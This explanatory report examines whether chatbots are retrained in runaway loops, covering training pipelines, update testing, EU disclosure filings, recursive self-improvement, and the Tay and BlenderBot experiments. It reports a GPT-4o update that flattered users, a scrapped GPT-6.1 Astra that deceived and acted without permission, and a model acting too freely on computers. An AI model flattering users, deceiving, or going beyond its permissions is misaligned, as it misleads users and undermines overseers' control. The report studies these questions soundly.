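# Are deployed chatbots and image generators retrained in a runaway loop?

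## What retraining is, and what a runaway loop would require

Retraining means changing an AI model after its developer has built it, by training it further on new data. Developers do this from time to time with the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and image generators such as Midjourney. It does not happen continuously or by itself in standard products, which produce their answers from a fixed file of numbers that chatting does not alter. Many people believe that a chatbot learns a little from each conversation, and if it did, it would be reasonable to worry that a system in constant use might rewrite itself out of anyone's control. Developers do train new versions later, partly on material that earlier versions produced, and whether that slower process could become a runaway loop is a harder question.

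Nobody seems to have measured how many people believe that chatbots learn from their chats. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 2,301 American adults, 45% of whom thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, but none of the results it reports concern learning from chats. The available evidence is smaller in scale and more anecdotal. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024) that he had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 users in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), and some of them thought ChatGPT's memory feature was a kind of continuous training on their chats. Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) includes the belief that the models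 learn from chats.

It is easy to think, mistakenly, that a chatbot learns from its conversations, because people do and a chatbot imitates a person. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, point out that chatbots asked about themselves often answer that they are learning systems. There is some truth in the idea, because OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations to train later models unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

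### One model, from first training to release

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. They store what it has learned, and only training or direct editing changes them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. After each guess, the training software shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right word, so the penalty is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. Image generators also learn from patterns in how pixels relate to one another and to captions.

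Most companies publish little about their training runs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a training calendar for a model with 32 billion weights.

The first and largest stage was pre-training, in which the model learned to predict about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It ran for nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and another 35 days on 1,024. The team then trained two copies of the model in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, heavy in mathematics and code, and merged them. A last short stage taught the model to handle long documents. After about 47 days they had a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

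Post-training, the stage that shapes a base model's behaviour, took about nine more days. The model first trained on example answers. The team ran this step four times, using a different setting each time for how far an update moves the weights, then spent about twelve hours testing and merging the results. Next, the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score called the reward signal, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from a simple check of the answer. Other systems may use users' ratings, which are a much less reliable target.

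All this took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the team's earlier work on smaller models to develop its recipe. The team also saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A developer can test a checkpoint, release it, or go back to it if later training makes the model worse at something. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend across the checkpoints before it, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The deployed model is the checkpoint answering users at a given time.

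### Why a fixed model seems to learn

A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its weights. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be held: the weights, the text the model is currently reading, and storage outside the model. Only a change to the weights is learning in the sense that matters for retraining.

The product sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, so a correction in the third message affects the fourth reply. A new chat starts without that correction. Users do not always realise this. The chat logs in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) include one user asking for a reminder of instructions they had given earlier, and another trying to continue a physics discussion that had ended when their laptop died. The model did not always correct these users.

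Memory features carry information between chats by storing a short note about the user and later adding it to the model's input. One example in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, records that the user relies on ChatGPT for advice because money is tight and doctors are hard to reach. The note is stored as text in a database, and the user can delete it. OpenAI therefore has separate settings for memory and for whether chats may be used to improve its models.

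Web search works the same way. The software pastes the search results into the model's input. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual knowledge in which retrieved text improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% without changing its weights.

Finally, the developer can edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on Anthropic's own site than with no system prompt. Filters around the model also affect which requests get answered. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights, but Fable blocks certain biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos will answer for vetted users.

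A chatbot can behave differently from one day to the next without any training in between, so a user's impression that "it has learned" is weak evidence that its weights have changed. Telling a model that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Standard chatbots do not adjust their weights during use. Some experimental systems do, and researchers have long been interested in continual learning, which means updating a model from new experience without losing what it knew.

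### What happens to the old model

Developers don't normally switch a model off to retrain it. The old checkpoint goes on serving users while the developer trains a new one elsewhere. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that Claude 3 ran on tens of thousands of identical servers that all loaded the same file, which never changed once loaded.

Olmo 3 is an example of the overlap. After releasing it, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result separately as Olmo 3.1. Copies of Olmo 3 that people had already downloaded did not change. Retraining therefore produces something like successive editions of a book. If a new edition is worse than the previous one, the developer can put the previous one back into service.

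### Five steps, and who carries them out

A feedback loop forms only if a model's outputs, or people's reactions to them, become training data for the next version. One turn of the loop has five steps.

1. **Produce outputs.** The deployed model does this whenever somebody uses it. A developer can also run a model privately to make synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use some.
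2. **Select data.** Users contribute by rating answers, and automatic filters throw out duplicates and junk. Staff decide what the filters look for.
3. **Change weights.** Software does the arithmetic. At the Allen Institute people still chose the settings and dealt with crashed runs.
4. **Test.** Much of this is automatic, but Anthropic also brings in outside evaluators.
5. **Release.** At Anthropic the outside evaluators' findings feed into a launch decision that the company makes.

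Outputs can also enter the second step indirectly. OpenAI trains on publicly available web pages, so a chatbot's answer posted on a forum could end up in a later model's pre-training data, even if the person who posted it had opted out of training on their chats.

Automating one or two of these steps does not close the loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort 1,250 research papers partly by who validates each improvement. In the first arrangement, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a proof checker, drives the changes while people audit the results and control release. They call the loop closed only in the third, where the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second, though they acknowledge that they can see work inside the leading companies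 only as far as the companies publish it. The customer-service agent in *CARE* (2026) is a clear example of the second arrangement. Software reviews the agent's past performance, finds the sources of its errors and trains the model, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before customers use it.

The value of a human gate depends on whether anyone is prepared to reject a candidate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that a loop can be nearly closed with many people still involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

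### Two meanings of "runaway"

People who fear a runaway loop may have either of two quite different things in mind.

Runaway improvement means gains in ability that lead to further gains, round after round, without human direction. It is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The "self" is purely structural, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it. The process could run through better code, better data or many cooperating agents, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, so it is not enough for AI to do a growing share of the work.

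How much they must add is a question with a fairly exact answer, at least in a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, hold human labour and computing power fixed and ask when progress would speed up anyway. Suppose training algorithms become 1% more efficient, so that a given level of ability takes less computation. Let *s* be the direct percentage change in the rate at which new improvements arrive. It is often low, because the easy ideas go first. Let *c* be the percentage rise in AI capability that the better algorithms bring, and *r* the percentage by which research speeds up for each 1% of extra capability. Progress accelerates on its own if

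*s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1.

With made-up values of 0.3 for *s*, 0.8 for *r* and 0.5 for *c*, the sum is 0.7. Algorithms keep getting better, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* doubles to 1.6, the sum is 1.1, and each gain brings on the next one faster. Because *r* and *c* multiply, a low value for either can prevent a runaway loop: very capable AI researchers achieve little if they have to wait for chips to run experiments on. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject the inference of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The values can also change over time, so a period of acceleration may end. The formula doesn't specify who is in charge. It holds the number of human researchers constant without setting it to zero, so acceleration under human direction would satisfy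 it.

Runaway drift is a change in behaviour, or a loss of quality, that grows with each round of retraining, and it can happen without any gain in ability. A chatbot might become more flattering with every version because users reward flattery, or an image generator might produce an ever narrower range of pictures. This growth is not automatic either. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that retraining settles down when a model has only a small influence on its own future data. Hardt also proves that, under suitable conditions, retraining can settle even when that influence is large, as long as something in the data does not depend on the model. *NOVA* (2026) similarly distinguishes retraining that stays anchored to a lasting outside source of data from retraining that does not.

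Either kind of runaway loop requires three conditions at once. The model's outputs must feed into the next round of retraining, and their effects must grow each round instead of fading or levelling off. The cycle must also continue without being stopped by a failed test, a person's refusal to release the model, or a shortage of chips or data.

The last condition works differently for drift and improvement. A test that measures the wrong thing can miss drift. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the variety of a model's predictions shrank well before the standard scores showed any trouble. Improvement produces good test results, which give developers a reason to continue, so stopping would take a deliberate decision or a physical limit. Improvement can also continue without a public release, since a developer can privately use a new model to help build its successor.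 The following sections examine whether these conditions hold, starting with what developers disclose about their own updates.

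## How developers say they update chat models

The most detailed public description of how a company updates a chatbot is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it under the same name in just under a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful.

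### One ChatGPT update, step by step

OpenAI starts from a base model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller dataset of ideal answers to a broad range of prompts. Both people and existing models write these answers, so an earlier model's text can enter at the start of post-training.

OpenAI next trains the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The model learns from its own outputs at this stage, but people at OpenAI choose the signals and decide how much each one counts.

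In the update it later withdrew, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. If that is right, users' ratings did not directly affect the weights in earlier updates.

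An update usually bundles many small changes. OpenAI tests each change separately, then combines them into one candidate model and evaluates it. Changes that look good alone can work badly together, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the flattery.

OpenAI then tests the candidate in four ways. Offline tests use fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and other topics. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly measure whether the model would help a malicious user, and a bad result can block the launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but in 2025 it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, giving a few users the candidate while the rest keep the current model. It compares the two groups' ratings and usage,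 and also asks users which of two answers they prefer.

People then decide whether to launch, and they can decide badly, as OpenAI admits it did in April 2025. The A/B test is also a poor check on whether a model has learned to please users too much. Users' approval can be both a reward in training and a result in the test, so such a model will probably do well.

### Do the 2026 documents describe the same order?

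Companies publish a system card or model card with most major models. These cards usually cover training briefly and tests at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three paragraphs on data and training, which mention filtered data and reinforcement learning.

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Claude Opus 4.7 went through pre-training, "substantial post-training" and testing before Anthropic decided to deploy it. In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a few kinds of misbehaviour had increased since the previous version, such as acting too freely when operating a computer, but judged none serious enough to affect the release. A new version can therefore pass testing even if it is worse than the last one in some respects.

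xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, describes a similar sequence for its chatbot Grok. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), pre-training led into a more targeted middle stage, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". "Synthetic" presumably means that software, possibly another model, gave some of the scores. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, likewise separates pre-training from post-training and mentions reinforcement learning.

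OpenAI has since begun requiring models to pass tests before its own staff can use them widely. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits its developers set, before it became broadly available inside the company as a coding agent. These tests matter to the question of a loop because a model can help build its successor without being released to the public.

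Developers also use models for testing. OpenAI uses automated attackers, including GPT-Red, to find prompts that make a model misbehave, and it trains new models against such attacks. For some of Astra's tests, it took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, to see whether the model had learned anything general. That is a sensible precaution, though models still generate both the training attacks and some of the test prompts. Other tests draw on real users' conversations, especially cases that existing models had handled poorly.

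Candidate models sometimes fail pre-release checks. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testers found more deception and a tendency to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI apparently chose not to release the stronger model despite strong commercial reasons to do so, which is better evidence that its pre-release checks work than any description of them.

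### How often new versions appear

Mark Sullivan counted flagship releases in a September 2026 analysis for the magazine *Fast Company*, which the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* reprinted in Arabic. Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. These averages cover only eight Anthropic models and six OpenAI models, so a single extra launch would change them a lot.

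The longer trend towards more frequent releases is clearer. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 8 flagship releases across seven companies in 2023 (from March onwards), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure works out at about one release per company every 55 days, close to Sullivan's numbers.

Developers release cheaper models even more often. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* reports that Google released three Gemini Flash models in six weeks. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and both companies released another model within about a week.

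The number of releases is a poor measure of how fast the underlying models are improving, even though I. J. Good's explosion would presumably produce many of them. Sullivan found that the interval between entirely new flagships had hardly changed during 2026 at either company, and that many of the extra releases repackaged an existing flagship at a different price. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that companies schedule releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations.

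### Why a release need not mean a new base model

Some releases involve no new weights. In late September OpenAI launched "dots", continuously running agents built on GPT-6 Astra. Models released under different names can also share weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*.

Other releases continue training from an existing checkpoint. The best evidence on this comes from the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The standard form has a field for any earlier model that the new one depends on. The table compares three of these summaries: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which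 SpaceXAI revised in August to cover Grok 4.6.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on an earlier model? | No | "Not applicable" | Yes, Grok 4.5 |
| Latest training data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026, with refinement afterwards |
| On the EU market | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Unnamed, including unreleased Anthropic models | Grok 4.3 and unnamed others |

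Grok 4.6 is the Grok 4.5 checkpoint with more post-training, partly on anonymised records of programmers' work in the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-6 Astra from an older model, but its training data included text, images, audio and video that older GPT models had generated. A new base model can therefore inherit a great deal from older models through its training data, even if it shares none of their weights.

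It is often hard to tell which sort of release a model is. OpenAI's filing also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so later versions of Astra may not get separate filings. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had the same difficulty with the previous generation. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group reports finding a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could not determine whether one was the base for the other.

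### Signs that the deployed model stays fixed

Developers who build software on a model need it to behave predictably, so companies sell named versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, describes "snapshots" that lock in one version of a model to keep its behaviour consistent. Some of xAI's version names appear to include dates. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, lists grok-4.20-0309-reasoning, where 0309 is probably 9 March.

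Knowledge cutoffs also suggest that chat models don't learn from their chats as they happen. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so without a web search it should know little about anything later. If it learned continuously from its chats, it would have picked up months of news from its users. OpenAI collected some training data for Astra as late as August and does not explain the gap, but the cutoff probably refers to pre-training and the later data to post-training. SpaceXAI states that Grok 4.5's January 2026 cutoff is for pre-training. A cutoff cannot rule out smaller changes, since a developer could adjust a model's tone every week without teaching it any news.

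Old versions also remain available alongside new ones until the company retires them. The independent tracker *xAI models* lists Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and three variants of Grok 4.20 as active, while xAI has withdrawn Grok 3 and the original Grok 4.

When a developer replaces a model, it can look to users as if the old one has learned. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the company retired an image model on 2 November 2026 and began sending requests for it to a newer, cheaper one, so customers did not have to change anything. Anyone who missed the notice would have seen the pictures change overnight, although nobody had retrained the old model.

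A product name identifies a model less precisely than a snapshot does. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so they may differ from the scores it first published. Several checkpoints can evidently share one name over time, but each still replaces the one before it.

### Does Grok update every week?

Grok is the best candidate for an exception. When the Grok 4.20 beta opened in February 2026, Elon Musk, xAI's head, promised weekly improvements. The news site LatestLY reported that a "Beta 2" was better at following instructions and handling scientific notation, and made fewer false claims about what it could do. Such changes could come from new weights, but some could also come from a new system prompt or other software around the model.

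xAI has disclosed little that would settle the matter. In the August filing it states that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after June 2026, without explaining what refinement involves or how often it happens. Read literally, this could describe continual learning. It could equally describe the ordinary practice of training a new checkpoint from the last one, which is how xAI made Grok 4.6. The second reading fits its other documents better. It tested Grok 4.5 mainly on what it calls the "final deployed checkpoint", and the 0309 versions of Grok 4.20 were still in its documentation under that name in late June, more than three months after their apparent date. The versions that developers pay for do not seem to change weekly. The consumer app might, and outsiders have no good way to check.

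EU disclosure rules would not necessarily reveal frequent retraining. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), a company that trains a model further after release must update its public summary of the training data every six months, or sooner in some cases. A company could make about 25 weekly updates to a model between filings six months apart.

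xAI's larger releases have been irregular. In June 2026 the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (2026), reported Musk's plan to release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of the year. The August release was Grok 4.6, a fine-tune. Grok 4.7 followed in September, and Sullivan describes it as wholly new. Its size supports that: Musk gave it 2.1 trillion weights, according to Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, against 1.5 trillion for the base model behind Grok 4.5, and ordinary fine-tuning does not add weights.

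### Which chats can become training data

A saved chat contains the model's answers as well as the user's words, so training new models on chats also trains them on the outputs of earlier models. The main companies all allow themselves to train on at least some consumer chats.

**OpenAI** may use chats from its coding product Codex as well as from ChatGPT, again subject to opt-outs. According to an independent tracker's page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI doesn't use data that businesses send through its API unless they opt in, and it keeps logs of that data for 30 days to look for abuse. In its EU filing, OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with Astra itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. This is probably because Astra had no public users before its release, so the chats were with older models.

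**Anthropic** began asking consumers in August 2025 to let it train on their chats. Unless users opted out, it would train on their new chats and coding sessions and keep their data for five years, Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Business, government, education and API customers are exempt, according to Dataconomy's *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline* (2025). Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes the same choice as opting in. It also lists two other sources of training data: chats that users submit as feedback and chats flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic adds in its filing for Claude Opus 5 that it may use data from employees' work with internal versions of its models, so the feedback loop does not depend on public release.

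**xAI** trains on consumers' chats with Grok by default. Users can turn this off in the settings or use a private chat, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*. According to the same page, xAI also trains on public posts on the social network X unless the user opts out, but it stopped using posts from the EU after a settlement with the Irish regulator.

**Google** lets users stop its Gemini app from saving their activity, which also keeps their future chats out of training in most cases. Under its 2025 terms, Google deleted saved chats after 18 months by default, but could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. **Meta** announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' conversations with its assistant and on adults' public posts, and offered a form for objecting.

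Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the EU filings available in July 2026. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all reported using both user data and synthetic data. Google had answered only three of the form's six questions about sources.

Outputs from earlier models reach the training of later ones at several companies and by more than one route, which meets one requirement for a loop. These policies are not evidence of whether the effects of those outputs grow from one version to the next.

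### When outsiders compared two versions

The best-known attempt to measure such changes from outside is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

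The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The prime test had used only prime numbers. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out whether a number was prime; the default guess had changed. The code had "failed" largely because the June version put formatting marks around it, which a person would delete, and the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

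Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-primes to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. The objection therefore explains much of the original result but perhaps not all of it. Either way, the change broke software that depended on GPT-4.

The study is weak evidence of runaway drift. GPT-3.5 got better at the prime test over the same three months, and GPT-4 improved on some other tasks. Two versions are also too few to show whether a change is growing. That would take a series of checkpoints, tested identically, and some way to separate the effect of recycled outputs from everything else the developer changed. The study was possible because OpenAI kept both versions available as fixed snapshots.

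### What company documents leave out

The largest gap in the filings is quantity. They show that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use chats and synthetic data, but readers can't tell whether these make up 1% of the training data or half of it. The filings give even the total size only in broad bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion" tokens. The EU intended some of this vagueness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail on the form varies by data source to protect trade secrets.

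The companies have often left out information requested on the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a grading method, which AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies to the summaries as they are published. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got C and D+, and Grok 4.5's got C for both. Some small open projects earned A+, so the form can evidently be filled in properly. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not naming the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data, the two details most relevant to a feedback loop.

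Nobody outside the companies audits these figures, as Maynard points out. A statement that a company "may use" chats gives it permission but doesn't show what it did with them. The companies' accounts of their update procedures are also hard to verify. OpenAI's 2025 account is candid, but it describes one company's practice at one time, and OpenAI wrote it in response to a public failure. No company publishes a full list of the candidates it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the tests block one.

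The EU's duty to publish applies to models on the market. Anthropic used unreleased models to make some of Claude Opus 5's training data, and the public doesn't know what those models were or what they were trained on.

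## Chatbots that learned from users after release, and why few do

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use users' chats as one of many sources of data when they train a new model. Microsoft and Meta built some earlier chatbots specifically to learn from the people who talked to them. Those bots are the nearest thing to a historical test of the popular fear of a runaway loop, although it is unclear how much, if anything, the most famous of them, Microsoft's Tay, learned from its users.

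### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and several messaging services on 23 March 2016. By the next day it had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Some of the tweets denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or insulted a well-known game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours.

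People often describe Tay as a model that Twitter users retrained to be racist, and Microsoft's statements encouraged that view. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the launch pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and the company's first explanation of the trouble, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

Microsoft disclosed much less about how the learning worked. It had built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay recorded conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Tay could also keep a simple profile of a user's nickname, favourite food and relationship status, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. A bot can do all of that by storing notes, as ChatGPT's memory does, so none of this shows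 whether Tay's weights changed during its day online.

Many of the worst Tay tweets in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* came from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay copied whatever the user typed, though the article assumed that Tay had absorbed hate speech "as part of her learning process". flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* (2016) argues that learning played no part in the offensive tweets. Its review of tens of thousands of tweets found that users had dictated nearly all the offensive ones. The post also relays another outsider's conclusion that Tay ran partly on hand-written rules from an open-source chatbot library. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft complained that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which is compatible with the post's argument.

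Not all of Tay's replies were dictated by users. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler unprompted. But that reply could have come from the public data Microsoft started with rather than from anything users had typed that day.

Tay is weak evidence of runaway drift, though it is good evidence of what strangers will do to a public chatbot. BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like this happening.

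### The self-feeding chatbot

Three years later, researchers at Stanford and Facebook built a chatbot and published its method, data and code in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019). The bot ranked 127,712 replies that people had written and sent the top one instead of writing its own, so better training meant better ranking.

After each user message, the software estimated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it saved the message as an example of a good thing to say at that point. If the estimate was lower, the bot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the user's answer. About half of these answers were lines the bot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. The team periodically retrained the bot on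 the old and new examples together, teaching it both to choose replies and to predict what feedback it would get.

The method depends on detecting the bot's mistakes, and the bot's own uncertainty was a poor guide to them. On a standard measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, uncertainty scored at most 0.56. A classifier based on the user's reaction, such as "What are you talking about?", scored 0.84 after only 1,000 training examples.

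Hancock and colleagues measured how often the bot picked the right reply out of 20. A bot that began with 20,000 examples from conversations between people improved from 30.3% to 39.7% after training on 60,000 new examples of each kind. One that began with 131,000 examples improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The same amount of new data helped much less when the bot was already better, whereas in runaway improvement it would help more. The experiment had only two rounds of feedback, though, and the users were paid crowdworkers.

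The team also tried training the bot on its own replies, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the replies that the software classified as satisfying the user, accuracy still fell, to 22.7%. The finished system therefore learned only from the human side of the conversation.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta tried something similar with the public in August 2022, when it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a website open to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot in its full title as an agent that "continually learns", but explains in a footnote that the training would take place in large batches and that the model would not change while people were using it.

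Users could give any message a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, the site asked whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised, and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The first public version had already learned from this kind of feedback from crowdworkers.

Meta expected some users to give false ratings on purpose. A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), measured how much such users could harm a classifier trained to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The classifier's error rate was 4% with honest contributors and 31% when half the contributors were trolls who mislabelled messages. Removing every troll would have lowered it to 8%, and the best automatic filter lowered it to 12%. That filter treated people as unreliable if their labels disagreed too often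 with a model's predictions. It worked better than judging each message separately, because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback that Meta collected from the public. Roughly 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, but they were more honest in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than in their conversations. A reward model, which learns to predict whether people would call a reply good, was right 80.7% of the time after training on the raw public ratings, and filtering out unreliable raters raised this only to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 judgements from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, although there were four times as many public ratings.

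The team then compared ways of training a smaller version of BlenderBot, with 3 billion weights, on the data. Adding everything users had typed made the bot worse, while adding everything the bot had said helped very slightly. The team got better results by having the reward model grade the bot's old replies, then training the bot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. They repeated this once, using fresh replies from the improved bot.

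| 3-billion-weight BlenderBot | Replies the reward model called good | Overlap with experts' replies (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| After one round | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| After two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

This is a small feedback loop in which a model improves by training on its own outputs. The gain was smaller in the second round on both measures. The first measure overstates the gain because it uses the same reward model that chose the training data. On the second measure, which the reward model did not determine, the bot gained 0.96 points in the first round and 0.28 in the second. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest a runaway loop.

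As a side effect of the first round, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, even though the bot's overall scores rose. The team corrected this by teaching the bot to decline the topics raised in such conversations. People judged 94.4% of replies from the final full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

### Why developers keep the weights fixed

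Meta's researchers wanted a chatbot that kept learning, but they chose to train it offline. There are several reasons to train offline, and only some are technical limits.

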